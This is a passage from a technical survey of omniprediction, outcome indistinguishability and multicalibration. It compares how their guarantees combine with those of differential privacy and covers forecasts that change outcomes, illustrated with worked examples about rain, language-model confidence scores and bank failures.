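The argument fails without convexity. *Omnipredictors* gives a counterexample that amounts to tossing three coins, where the outcome is yes if the number of heads is even. No single coin is correlated with the outcome, so no weighted sum of the coins is either. A predictor that always gives 0.5 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for all weighted sums, and anyone who uses it to guess the outcome will be right half the time. But the rule "guess yes if there are at least two heads" is right three quarters of the time, because it fails only when all three coins match. This rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it isn't a weighted sum, and the theorem doesn't cover it as a rival. The theorem also doesn't cover a non-convex loss that applies the threshold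 to a rival's output.

### Comparing losses on real and simulated outcomes

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a second way to achieve omniprediction. If outcomes were drawn from the predictor's probabilities, the predictor would equal $p^*$, and acting on its predictions would give an expected loss no higher than any rival's. So it is enough for losses to be about the same on real outcomes $o$ as on outcomes $\tilde o$ simulated from the predictor's probabilities.

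This has to hold for two kinds of loss. Decision OI means that, for every loss in the family, the average loss of a person who follows the predictor is the same on real and simulated outcomes, up to $\varepsilon$. Hypothesis OI means the same for each rival. Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(o,k_\ell(p(x)))]\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde o,k_\ell(p(x)))]+\varepsilon\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde o,c(x))]+\varepsilon\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(o,c(x))]+2\varepsilon .$$

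Loss OI requires the difference between the rival's loss and the follower's loss to be about the same on real and simulated outcomes.

Decision OI is useful in its own right because it lets users work out in advance the losses they will incur by following the forecast. Suppose Mia leaves her umbrella at home on half of all days, and the forecast chance of rain on those days averages 0.1. She expects an average loss from getting wet of 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.25 per day. If it rains on 12% of those days, her actual loss is 0.30. Researchers also use the name decision calibration for requirements that predicted losses match actual ones for people who act on the forecast.

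To find out which predictors satisfy these conditions, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues look at how much the outcome matters once someone has acted, $\partial\ell(t)=\ell(1,t)-\ell(0,t)$. For Mia this is 5 if she left the umbrella at home and 0 if she took it. For any rule that assigns an action $t(x)$ to each case, the real loss minus the simulated loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(o-p(x))\,\partial\ell(t(x))\bigr].$$

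When someone follows the predictor, $t$ depends only on the score, so ordinary calibration over the whole population makes this small. When someone follows a rival, the expression is a multiaccuracy error. For Mia, it is 5 times the error on the days when the rival leaves the umbrella at home. So calibration and multiaccuracy are enough, provided that multiaccuracy covers the right functions of the rivals' outputs. Which functions those are depends on the losses:

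| Losses | Rivals' outputs | Condition that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, with limited slope | Numbers | Multicalibration for the rivals |
| Squared error, logistic loss and others of that type | Numbers | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for the rivals |
| Any bounded loss | Yes or no | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for the rivals |
| Limited slope, convex or not | Numbers | Calibration, and multiaccuracy on every group of the form "this rival's output lies in this narrow range" |
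| Any bounded loss | Numbers | Calibration, and multiaccuracy for every bounded function of a rival's output |

The second and third rows need only calibrated multiaccuracy, which takes much less computation to achieve than multicalibration. An algorithm can alternate between correcting the multiaccuracy errors that a weak agnostic learner finds and recalibrating the scores. Both steps lower squared error, so recalibrating never undoes the overall progress. If the learner returns functions with correlation at least $\sigma$, the algorithm calls it about $1/\sigma^2$ times. The best bound that Gopalan, Hu and colleagues cite for multicalibration is $1/(\alpha^2\sigma^4)$. With $\alpha=\sigma=0.1$, the bounds are 100 calls and a million calls, ignoring constants, but the true gap may be smaller because both are upper bounds. Ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights produces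 a multiaccurate predictor. In preliminary experiments, a program of fewer than 100 lines matched or beat the best linear predictor trained for each of several common losses.

Neither theorem contains the other. Loss OI requires losses to match on real and simulated outcomes, which is more than omniprediction needs. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the forecast is always 0.5. A rival forecaster announces 0.25 on every dry day, and on rainy days announces 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The rival's average is 0.25 on both kinds of day, so its output is uncorrelated with rain and the forecast is perfectly multicalibrated with respect to it. But if the loss is the fourth power of the error, the rival's average loss is 0.377 on real outcomes and 0.330 on simulated ones, so loss OI fails at small $\varepsilon$. The forecast still has a lower loss than the rival, 0.0625 on both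 real and simulated outcomes.

In the other direction, loss OI can require multiaccuracy for functions far more complicated than the rivals, and finding errors on those functions may be much harder. For convex losses in general, only the multicalibration theorem gives a guarantee that requires just a learner for the rivals. For squared error and logistic loss, calibrated multiaccuracy gives a stronger guarantee and is easier to achieve.

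### Why calibration has to accompany multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy without calibration can be useless for decisions. Suppose there are four equally common types of question, and a model answers types A, B and C correctly and type D incorrectly. A predictor of whether each answer is correct gives 1 to A, B and D and 0 to C. Its average score, 0.75, matches the model's accuracy, so it is multiaccurate for the group of all questions. But someone who trusts the answers scored 1 and rejects those scored 0 is right only half the time, while someone who trusts every answer is right three quarters of the time.

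A user with outcome data could repair this predictor by noticing that all the answers scored 0 are correct. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, construct a case where this repair is impossible. Some rival is again right 75% of the time, but the two outcomes are equally likely at every score, so no way of converting the scores into guesses beats chance. If a rival is right more than 75% of the time, rounding a perfectly multiaccurate predictor's scores to the nearer of 0 and 1 is guaranteed to beat chance. The guaranteed accuracy starts at 50% and rises two percentage points for each point above 75, so if a rival is right 90% of the time, rounding is right at least 80% of the time.

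If a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated, its rounded version does at least as well as the best rival in the class, apart from the permitted errors. Calibration ensures that outcomes are easier to guess where the score is further from one half. A calibrated predictor could still give 0.5 to everything, but multiaccuracy rules this out when some rival is correlated with the outcomes, because the predictions must have the same correlation with that rival.

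### Does omniprediction require multicalibration?

Omniprediction alone doesn't imply multicalibration, since a weaker condition that takes less computation is often enough to guarantee it. A stricter version, swap omniprediction, does imply multicalibration. It allows the rival and the loss to be different at each score, just as the worst group can be in swap multicalibration.

To see why this forces multicalibration, take squared error, for which the user simply announces the score $v$. Suppose that, among the cases with this score, a group that makes up a share $m_v$ of the whole population has a calibration gap of $g_v$. A rival could announce $v+g_v$ for the group's members and $v$ for everyone else. By the same calculation as for the patching algorithm, this lowers squared error by $m_vg_v^2$. If no combination of such rivals can win by more than $\varepsilon$ in total, then $\sum_v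 m_vg_v^2\le\varepsilon$, and it follows that

$$\sum_v m_v|g_v|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

So a swap omniprediction error of 0.0001 against rivals of this form limits the swap multicalibration error to 0.01. In Casacuberta and colleagues' ranking, swap omniprediction belongs at the top with multicalibration, and calibrated multiaccuracy is too weak to imply its counterpart for guessing outcomes.

### How much data it takes

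The loss OI procedure originally needed about $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ outcomes, which is $10^{20}$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Learning a good rule for one known loss takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 10,000. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) closed almost all of this gap. Its method handles all bounded losses that are convex or have limited slope, and many others, with about as much data as one loss requires. As with a single loss, the amount of data still depends on how rich the benchmark class is. Multicalibration, by comparison, needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ outcomes, or a million.

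The saving comes from replacing calibration with a weaker condition, which Okoroafor and colleagues call proper calibration. Mia does the same thing at every forecast below 1/5, so what matters to her is the total error below that threshold. Errors at 0.08 and 0.12 that go in opposite directions cancel. Other users have other thresholds, so it is enough, up to a factor of two, that

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{sign}(\theta-p(x))\,(o-p(x))\bigr]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every threshold }\theta.$$

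Suppose a forecaster uses 100 equally common scores that are alternately 0.02 too low and 0.02 too high. The expected calibration error is 0.02. But the errors on each side of any threshold cancel except for at most one score, so the threshold error is at most 0.0004. Losses with more than two actions reduce to combinations of such thresholds.

The algorithm meets this condition and multiaccuracy together by going through the sample one case at a time. For each case, it chooses at random between two neighbouring predictions whose possible errors offset each other, much like the forecaster who keeps tallies in the rain game. The finished predictor's scores are partly random, but the technique of Noarov and Roth, described earlier, produces fixed scores.

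Omniprediction may need far more training examples when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) gives an upper bound of order $k/\varepsilon^{k+1}$ examples for $k$ outcomes, plus the number needed to learn to compete with the benchmark class. For ten diagnoses and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first term alone is a trillion. With two outcomes, that term is of order $1/\varepsilon^3$, which is more than Okoroafor and colleagues need, so the bound may be far from the best possible.

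### What a user of AI reports gains

Suppose a language model attaches a confidence score to each answer, and checking an answer takes one minute. An unchecked mistake loses a hobbyist 5 minutes and does a pharmacist as much harm as losing 100 minutes. The hobbyist should rely on answers with a score of at least 0.8, and the pharmacist on those with at least 0.99. If the scores are calibrated, these are the best policies that use only the score. If the scores come from an omnipredictor, the policies also do nearly as well as every rule in the benchmark class, which might include "check any answer that mentions a dose" or "check any answer longer than a page". Both people can set their thresholds without seeing the developer's data or telling the developer their losses.

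How much extra loss "nearly" allows depends on the stakes. If the calibration and multiaccuracy errors are both at most 0.01, the extra loss is at most 2 × 0.01 times the time lost to a mistake. This bound is 0.1 minutes per answer for the hobbyist and 2 minutes for the pharmacist, which is longer than the 1 minute the pharmacist would need to check each answer. To bring the pharmacist's bound down to 0.1 minutes, both errors would have to be at most 0.0005.

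The benchmark class matters just as much. If it contains only the rules "always check" and "never check", an uninformative predictor that gives every answer the overall accuracy rate is a perfect omnipredictor. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a predictor is an omnipredictor unless the developer also specifies the class. An expert who notices something that no rule in the class uses may make much better decisions than someone who relies on the scores.

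Every family of losses considered here includes only losses that add up case by case, which leaves some losses out. For example, an engineer may need ten answers to be right at once, each with a score of 0.9. All ten are right 35% of the time if mistakes are independent, but 90% of the time if mistakes always occur together. The scores can be perfectly calibrated in both situations, so the engineer can't tell from them which one applies. The definition of omniprediction also assumes that acting on a prediction doesn't change the outcome.

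Finally, the guarantee is an average over the whole population of questions. If the permitted extra loss averages 0.02 per question, all of it could fall on the 1% of questions about drug interactions, at 2 per question. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues show that multicalibration for every combination of a group and a rival gives omniprediction inside each group, which also lets users have different loss functions for different groups. But the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the group's size. For rivals with outputs between −1 and 1, it is 20 times larger for a group that is a tenth of the population. No version of the guarantee limits the loss on a single answer. If the scores are calibrated, a pharmacist who relies on answers scored 0.99 will still be wrong on about one in a hundred of them, and can't tell from the scores which one.

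## Combining and reusing guarantees, compared with differential privacy

The engineer who needs ten answers to be right at once has to combine ten probabilities, and nothing described so far guarantees the result. Other people average two forecasts, round them, or feed them into another program. Ideally, a predictor's guarantee would still hold after all of these uses. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record, keeps its guarantee unusually well. It is a useful comparison because, like outcome indistinguishability (OI), it limits how well tests can distinguish two sources of data.

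### What differential privacy promises

Suppose a hospital publishes statistics about its patients. A mechanism $M$ is a program that takes a database and produces a partly random output. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. The mechanism is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

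Here $\varepsilon$ limits a ratio, whereas in OI it limits a difference. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, including Ana's record in the database makes any result at most 10.5% more likely. A positive $\delta$ allows small exceptions.

The hospital can publish a count of diabetic patients at $\varepsilon=0.1$ by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 14. One person changes the count by at most 1, which is hard to detect under that much noise.

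The definition is equivalent to a limit on guessing. Someone sees the published result and guesses whether Ana's record was in the database. Let $F$ be the chance of a false alarm (guessing that it was when it wasn't) and $R$ the chance of missing her when it was. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, show that a mechanism is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private exactly when every test satisfies

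$$F+e^{\varepsilon}R\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{and}\quad e^{\varepsilon}F+R\ge 1-\delta$$

for all neighbouring databases. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) expresses the same limit as a curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false alarm rate. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects Ana at most 5.5% of the time. Adding the two inequalities shows that no test has an advantage above 0.05, so if Ana is equally likely to be in or out, nobody can guess correctly more than 52.5% of the time. This holds however much computing power they have.

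### Why privacy survives reuse

Post-processing, which is any computation on a released output that doesn't go back to the database, can't weaken differential privacy. Processing the output and then testing the result is itself a test of the original output, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every such test.

Processing a differentially private output can make it useless, but it stays private. For example, a program that prints 7 whatever the database contains is perfectly private.

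When several differentially private releases concern the same people, the basic composition rule adds up their $\varepsilon$ values and their $\delta$ values. A hundred releases at $\varepsilon=0.1$ have a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 10. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this total to a monetary budget, because giving one release a larger share makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others.

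A total of 10 is a weak guarantee, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, but it is also very pessimistic. Suppose each release is a yes or a no, and the chance of a yes is 52.5% if Ana is in the database and 47.5% if she isn't. To reach the full ratio of 22,000, all 100 answers have to point the same way. If she is in the database, the chance of 100 yeses is about $10^{-28}$. Usually the answers point in both directions and mostly cancel. The advanced rule makes use of this by accepting a small extra failure probability $\delta'$. For $k$ releases, the total is

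$$k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} .$$

With $k=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta'=10^{-6}$, this is 1.05 + 5.26, or about 6.3. A tighter formula from Kairouz and colleagues gives about 5.8.

Kairouz and colleagues also worked out the exact limit, a list of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pairs that all hold at once. For these 100 releases, one of the pairs is $\varepsilon=0$ with $\delta$ about 0.38. An observer with no prior reason to favour either possibility will therefore be right at most 69% of the time when guessing whether Ana's record was used. The total of 6.3 alone would guarantee only that the observer is right at most 99.8% of the time.

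These rules hold even if an opponent chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as long as every release uses fresh randomness. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) attributes the success of the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition to how it behaves under post-processing and composition, and to the protection it gives small groups of people.

### Processing a prediction

Whether OI survives post-processing depends on what the processing changes.

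If someone transforms the records (the cases and their outcomes), a test of the transformed records is also a test of the originals that applies the transformation first, as with privacy. But OI covers only the tests in a stated class, so the guarantee holds for the transformed records only if the class contains this combined test.

Suppose a predictor passes every test that reads one line of a patient's file and the outcome. Patients fall into four equally common types, who take drug A, drug B, both or neither. Half of the patients who take both survive, compared with 90% of everyone else. The predictor gives a survival probability of 0.6 to patients who take both, 0.8 to those who take one and 1 to those who take neither. Its average prediction matches the survival rate among patients who take A (0.7) and among those who don't (0.9), and likewise for B, so no one-line test has any advantage.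 A program then replaces each file with a single line that records whether the patient takes both drugs. A one-line test that outputs 1 for patients who take both and survive now does so on 12.5% of real records and 15% of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.025.

A stronger definition can prevent some of these failures. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines multicalibration as requiring the joint distribution of a case's group membership, outcome and score to be nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes. Any computation on these three, however complicated, then preserves the guarantee. The guarantee applies to one group at a time, but a "group" can be any label, including one that records both drugs.

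Someone may also use the probability to choose an action. Omniprediction covers this, for the losses and rival rules that it names.

Finally, changing the probability itself can break the guarantee. Suppose every outcome is the toss of a fair coin and the predictor always gives 1/2. Then no test has any advantage. If a program squares the predictions, they become 1/4. The test that outputs 1 whenever the outcome is 1 now does so on half of the real outcomes and a quarter of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 1/4. A larger test class wouldn't have helped, because the original predictor already passed every possible test. Squaring loses no information, since anyone who knows about it can take the square root, but the new number is wrong as a probability.

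Small changes to the predictions add little multicalibration error. For example, rounding to the nearest tenth moves each prediction by at most 0.05, so under the three-part definition it adds at most 0.05 to the error. Rounding can also help bound the error under strict multicalibration, another definition from Dwork, Lin and colleagues, which, like swap multicalibration, allows a different worst group at each score. If the original error is $\varepsilon$, rounding to the 11 values 0, 0.1, …, 1 gives a strict error of at most $11\varepsilon+0.05$, which is 0.061 when $\varepsilon=0.001$.

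### Correct ratings that combine badly

Suppose a language model copies two claims from the same document, and half of such documents are reliable. Both claims are true if the document is reliable and false otherwise. A predictor rates each claim at 1/2, the best possible rating given the information it has, and no test that examines one claim at a time can distinguish the claims' actual truth values from fair coin flips.

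A reader who wants the probability that both claims are true might multiply the ratings and get 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. A test that looks at both claims and outputs 1 when both are true distinguishes the real outcomes from outcomes simulated using each rating separately, with an advantage of 1/4.

No other formula would fix this, because the two ratings don't determine the chance that both claims are true. If the claims have probabilities $a$ and $b$, that chance can be anything from $\max(0,a+b-1)$ to $\min(a,b)$. For two ratings of 1/2, the range is 0 to 1/2. It is much narrower when both claims are nearly certain. Two claims rated 0.99 are both true with a probability between 0.98 and 0.99, and ten such claims are all true with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. So a reader can safely combine a few very confident ratings by adding up the chances of error.

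Averaging can also fail. Suppose an answer is right exactly when its source is reliable ($x_1 = 1$) and its arithmetic is correct ($x_2 = 1$), where independent fair coin tosses set $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 or 1. One checker sees only the source, and another sees only the arithmetic.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Answer right? | Source checker | Arithmetic checker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
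| 1 | 0 | No | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each checker is perfectly calibrated. For example, when the source checker gives 1/2, the answer is right half the time. But the average of their scores is badly calibrated, because answers that average 1/4 are never right and answers that average 1/2 are always right.

The average is still more accurate than either checker, with a Brier score of about 0.094 compared with 0.125 for each of them, because it combines information that neither has alone. Changing its predictions of 1/4 to 0 and 1/2 to 1 would make them perfect, but finding that correction requires outcome data.

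Averaging two predictors preserves the weakest form of OI, in which tests use only the case and its outcome. A test's advantage is then the absolute value of $\mathbb{E}[(p^*(x)-p(x))\,\delta_A(x)]$. If two predictors keep this within $\varepsilon$ for the same tests, so does their average, because the expectation for the averaged predictor is the average of the two expectations. The argument fails when tests also use the score, because averaging changes which cases share a score.

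### Testing many cases together

A test might examine a hundred cases together. It could count the yes outcomes, for instance, and compare the total with the sum of the predictions. In multiple-sample OI, a test receives $k$ independently drawn cases, either all with real outcomes or all with simulated ones. Dwork and colleagues derive a limit on its advantage from the single-case guarantee, using what cryptographers call a hybrid argument:

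1. Start with $k$ cases that all have real outcomes.
2. Replace the outcomes with simulated ones, one case at a time. After $k$ replacements, every outcome is simulated.
3. Suppose one of these replacements changes how often the test outputs 1 by more than $\varepsilon$. We can then build a test for a single case. Put that case in the position where the replacement happened, fill the other $k-1$ positions with cases of our own, and run the large test. This single-case test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, which the guarantee rules out.
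4. So each replacement changes the test's output rate by at most $\varepsilon$, and all $k$ together change it by at most $k\varepsilon$.

The argument requires the cases to be independent draws from the population, so the bound doesn't apply to two claims copied from one document. It also requires the class of single-case tests to contain the test built in step 3. That test fills the other positions with both real and simulated outcomes, so it needs either real data and access to the predictor, or suitable cases already stored inside it.

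With $k=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out because an advantage can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires a single-case $\varepsilon$ of 0.001. At the best possible rate for multicalibration, that takes about a billion outcomes, compared with about a million for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

The true advantage may be much smaller than $k\varepsilon$. If a predictor gives 0.50 to events that happen 51% of the time, the best test of a single outcome has an advantage of 0.01, and the best test of 100 outcomes has an advantage of only about 0.08. If the predictor instead gives 0 to events that happen 1% of the time, the single-outcome advantage is again 0.01, but a test that checks whether any of 100 outcomes is yes has an advantage of about 0.63, because 63% of real batches and no simulated ones contain a yes.

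The advanced rule for privacy has no direct counterpart here because it relies on a limit on the ratio between probabilities. OI limits only the difference, and chances of 1% and 0 differ by just 0.01 but have an infinite ratio. The $\varepsilon$ of OI therefore behaves like the $\delta$ of differential privacy, and the values of $\delta$ for separate releases add up even under the advanced rule.

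### Why privacy combines more easily

Differential privacy covers every test, while OI covers only a stated class. That might seem to explain the difference, but there is a version of differential privacy with a limited test class, and it combines well. Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, in *Computational Differential Privacy* (2009), require privacy only against efficient algorithms. In one of their definitions, every efficient algorithm $A$ must satisfy

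$$\Pr[A(M(D))=1]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(M(D'))=1]+\text{a negligible amount}.$$

Another definition is closer in form to OI. It requires that there be an ordinary differentially private mechanism whose output no efficient algorithm can tell apart from the real mechanism's output. That second mechanism does not have to be efficient.

The weaker requirement can allow much more accurate results. Suppose two hospitals each hold a long list of yes-or-no entries and want to know in how many places the lists differ. Mironov and colleagues built a protocol with computational privacy, and its error stays about the same however long the lists are. The error of their protocol with ordinary differential privacy can grow in proportion to the number of differences. If the lists differ in 100,000 places and the permitted error is 10%, that protocol could be off by 10,000.

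Computational privacy survives any efficient post-processing, because an efficient computation followed by an efficient test is itself an efficient test. Inefficient processing can destroy the privacy. For example, a hospital that publishes an encrypted database satisfies the definition, but someone with enough computing power to break the cipher could read every record. Mironov and colleagues report that the privacy parameters get worse only in proportion to the number of releases.

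So a limited test class can work well if it contains the combinations that people need, as the class of all efficient algorithms does and the class of one-line tests does not. But even OI against every efficient test would not make it safe to square a prediction or multiply two ratings, so those failures must have another cause.

Guarantees combine differently under differential privacy and outcome indistinguishability (OI) because the two definitions compare different things. Differential privacy compares a program's behavior on two databases. The designer chooses the noise, makes it independent for each release, and can prove the guarantee from the program before collecting any records. OI compares a predictor with the world. Whether two claims tend to be true together depends on the world, and the developer can learn it only from cases where someone checked both claims. Separate records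 for each claim don't contain this information, however many there are. Any guarantee learned from outcomes also applies only to the population they came from.

The need for data also limits how small the errors can be. In cryptography, the additive error might be $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, so the sum of a hundred such errors is still negligible. Training a multicalibrated predictor to an error that small would take about $10^{36}$ observed outcomes. Its error is more likely to be around 0.01, and a hundred errors of that size add up to 1.

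### Repairs and what they cost

A simple way to fix the problem with the two checkers is to train one predictor that must satisfy both sets of tests. Suppose its average prediction must exactly match the fraction of right answers among those with reliable sources, unreliable sources, correct arithmetic and incorrect arithmetic. Answers with unreliable sources or incorrect arithmetic are never right, so the predictor must give all of them 0. Half of the answers with reliable sources are right, so the remaining answers, where both checks succeed, must get 1. The predictor is then right every time. In general, such a predictor may still make errors, but it keeps both sets of guarantees. The developer can start from the average of the two checkers and patch it. Patching requires cases that have known outcomes and include the information from both checkers.

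Some guarantees extend to new groups without more training. If a predictor's population-weighted multicalibration error is at most $\varepsilon$ both for the whole population and for smokers, it is at most $2\varepsilon$ for non-smokers, because subtracting the smokers' errors from the whole population's gives the non-smokers' errors. Guarantees also extend to weighted sums of functions. If several functions each have a covariance of at most $\alpha$ with the outcome among cases with the same score, a weighted sum of them has a covariance of at most $3\alpha$ when the absolute values of the weights add up to 3.

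Calibration on each of two groups doesn't guarantee calibration on their overlap. Suppose 90% of patients survive if they take exactly one of drugs A and B, and 50% survive otherwise. If equal numbers of patients take only A, only B, both and neither, a prediction of 0.7 for everyone is perfectly calibrated among those who take A and among those who take B. But it is 0.2 too high for those who take both.

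The developer can add the overlaps to the collection. A thousand groups have about 500,000 pairwise overlaps. Adding all of them at $\varepsilon=0.01$ raises the number of outcomes needed by only about 6% under Noarov and Roth's formula, ignoring constants. But an algorithm that checks the groups one by one would take about 500 times as long. The predictor may also have to grow if the new tests are more complex. Dwork, Lin and colleagues prove there is no counterpart here to a pseudorandom generator, which can be much smaller than the tests it passes. Instead of adding every overlap, the developer can choose tests to suit the intended use, as Gopalan and colleagues did for decisions with loss OI.

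For claims that may depend on each other, the most complete repair is to predict joint outcomes. Two claims have four joint outcomes: both true, only the first true, only the second true, or neither. A predictor that gives each one a probability can represent any connection between the claims. But the number of joint outcomes doubles with each added claim, and in the bound of Dwork, Lin and colleagues, the amount of data for multicalibration grows roughly as $(1/\varepsilon)^l$ for $l$ outcomes, leaving out smaller factors. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, that term is about 10,000 for two claims, 100 million for three and $10^{1024}$ for ten. This is an upper bound, so multicalibration may need less data.

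Low-degree multicalibration needs far fewer cases, because its bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, apart from smaller factors. For ten claims and 63 million groups, degree 2 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ requires about 2.5 million cases, ignoring constants. But an error of 0.1 is very large when the 1,024 joint outcomes have an average probability of about 0.001.

The engineer may need only the chance that all ten answers are right, rather than all 1,024 probabilities. The developer can then treat "all ten are right" as a single yes-or-no outcome and train a predictor for it directly. This takes no more examples than any other yes-or-no prediction, although each example is now a set of ten checked answers. But the developer has to know in advance which combination the engineer will need, because a predictor trained on "all ten are right" doesn't give the chance that at least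 nine are.

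## Reports that change the outcome, and populations that change

Every guarantee so far assumes that publishing a prediction doesn't affect the outcome. Most also assume that future cases come from the same population as past ones, but either assumption can fail.

### When a forecast affects the outcome

Suppose an agency publishes a probability of failure for each of 100 similar banks. If it publishes 0.9, depositors rush to withdraw their money and 90 of the banks fail. If it publishes 0.1, depositors stay calm and 10 fail. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and no distinguisher has an advantage against either. Both have a Brier score of 0.09, so they are equally accurate by that measure, although the first leads to 80 more failures.

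Researchers call predictions that influence outcomes performative. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts were generally impossible, because people can defeat a forecast by reacting to it. In 1954 Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that calibrated performative forecasts exist. Let $g(p)$ be the chance of a yes when the published forecast is $p$. The forecast is correct if $g(p)=p$. If $g$ is continuous, at least one forecast between 0 and 1 must be correct. For the banks, both 0.1 and 0.9 are correct.

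But $g$ can also jump. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of graduating without tutoring and an 80% chance with it, and the school tutors everyone whose forecast is below 0.7. Any forecast below 0.7 then raises the chance to 0.8, and any other forecast leaves it at 0.5, so no single forecast is correct.

Perdomo's solution is to randomise between two nearly equal forecasts. Here the forecaster could give 0.699 to a random two thirds of such students, who then get tutoring, and 0.7 to the rest. Overall, 70% of the students graduate, almost exactly as forecast, but the rate is 80% among the tutored students and 50% among the rest. The forecasts pass because Perdomo allows only tests whose response changes gradually with the forecast, and these can barely distinguish 0.699 from 0.7.

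Forecasts that pass these tests can still be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of a yes is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any higher forecast. A forecaster who randomises between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes every gradual test, but the squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst any forecast could get. Always announcing 0 would reduce it to 0.01, because the outcome would then be yes only 1% of the time.

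Forecasts that pass suitable tests are performatively stable, meaning that their squared error on the outcomes that followed them is no higher than that of any rival in a benchmark class. But this comparison can be unfair to the rivals. After the agency publishes 0.9 and 90 banks fail, a rival forecast of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.73 on those outcomes. If the agency had published 0.1, that forecast's error would have been 0.09. Performative optimality instead judges each forecast by the outcomes it would have produced.

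### Predicting the effect of each decision

To choose between announcing 0.1 and 0.9, the agency needs to know what would happen after each. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) therefore uses a predictor $p(x,a)$ that gives the probability of a yes in case $x$ if someone takes decision $a$. The decision might be an announcement, a medical treatment or an offer of tutoring. Nature's probability $p^*(x,a)$ also depends on the decision.

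In their setting, called outcome performativity, a decision can affect the outcome of its own case in any way, but it can't change the case's description, the mix of cases or the outcomes of other cases. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives graduation forecasts as an example that fits and car navigation as one that doesn't, because a driver's travel time depends on the routes recommended to other drivers. The bank example fits only if a run on one bank doesn't spread to the others.

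The loss can now express a wish to influence the outcome. A regulator might lose 1 for every bank that fails, while a speculator who has bet against the banks loses 1 for every bank that survives. For each loss $\ell$, let $f_\ell(x)$ be the decision with the lowest expected loss if $p$ is right. A performative omnipredictor satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(x,f_\ell(x),o)\bigr]\le\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(x,h(x),o)\bigr]+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\ell\text{ in }\mathcal{L},$$

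where $\mathcal{H}$ is a class of rival decision rules and the outcome $o$ on each side is the one that follows that side's decision.

Kim and Perdomo adapt the two conditions from loss OI. Performative OI requires each rival rule $h$ to have about the same average loss on the real outcomes that follow its decisions as on outcomes simulated from $p(x,h(x))$. Performative decision OI requires the same of the rules $f_\ell$ that users derive from the predictor. If both conditions hold up to $\varepsilon$, the predictor is a performative omnipredictor with error at most $2\varepsilon$. The proof uses the same chain of inequalities as the proof for ordinary omniprediction.

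An ordinary model fitted to the data may miss how a report changes the outcome. Suppose half of all banks are large and half are small. A public warning lowers a large bank's chance of failing from 80% to 20%, because the government steps in, but raises a small bank's chance from 20% to 80%. If the agency tosses a coin to decide which banks to warn, the failure rate is 50% among large banks, small banks, warned banks and unwarned banks alike. A logistic regression with one weight for size and another for warnings then predicts 0.5 for every bank, whether or not the agency warns it. Kim and Perdomo use an example with this structure. Performative OI detects the error by testing the rule "warn only large banks", under which 20% of banks fail in reality but 50% fail in simulation.

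The learning algorithm is another version of the patching algorithm that corrects the predictor whenever the gap for some rule and loss is at least $\varepsilon$. With two decisions, losses between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it stops after at most 200 corrections, however complicated Nature is.

The outcome data come from an experiment that assigns decisions at random. One experiment can evaluate many rules, because we can judge each rule by the records in which the random decision matches the rule's choice. With two decisions, 1,000 rules and 10 losses, about 10,000 records are enough to estimate every average loss to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. In the bank example, though, the experiment would mean warning the public about randomly chosen banks, which could make sound ones fail. Kim and Perdomo leave learning from ordinary records to future work.

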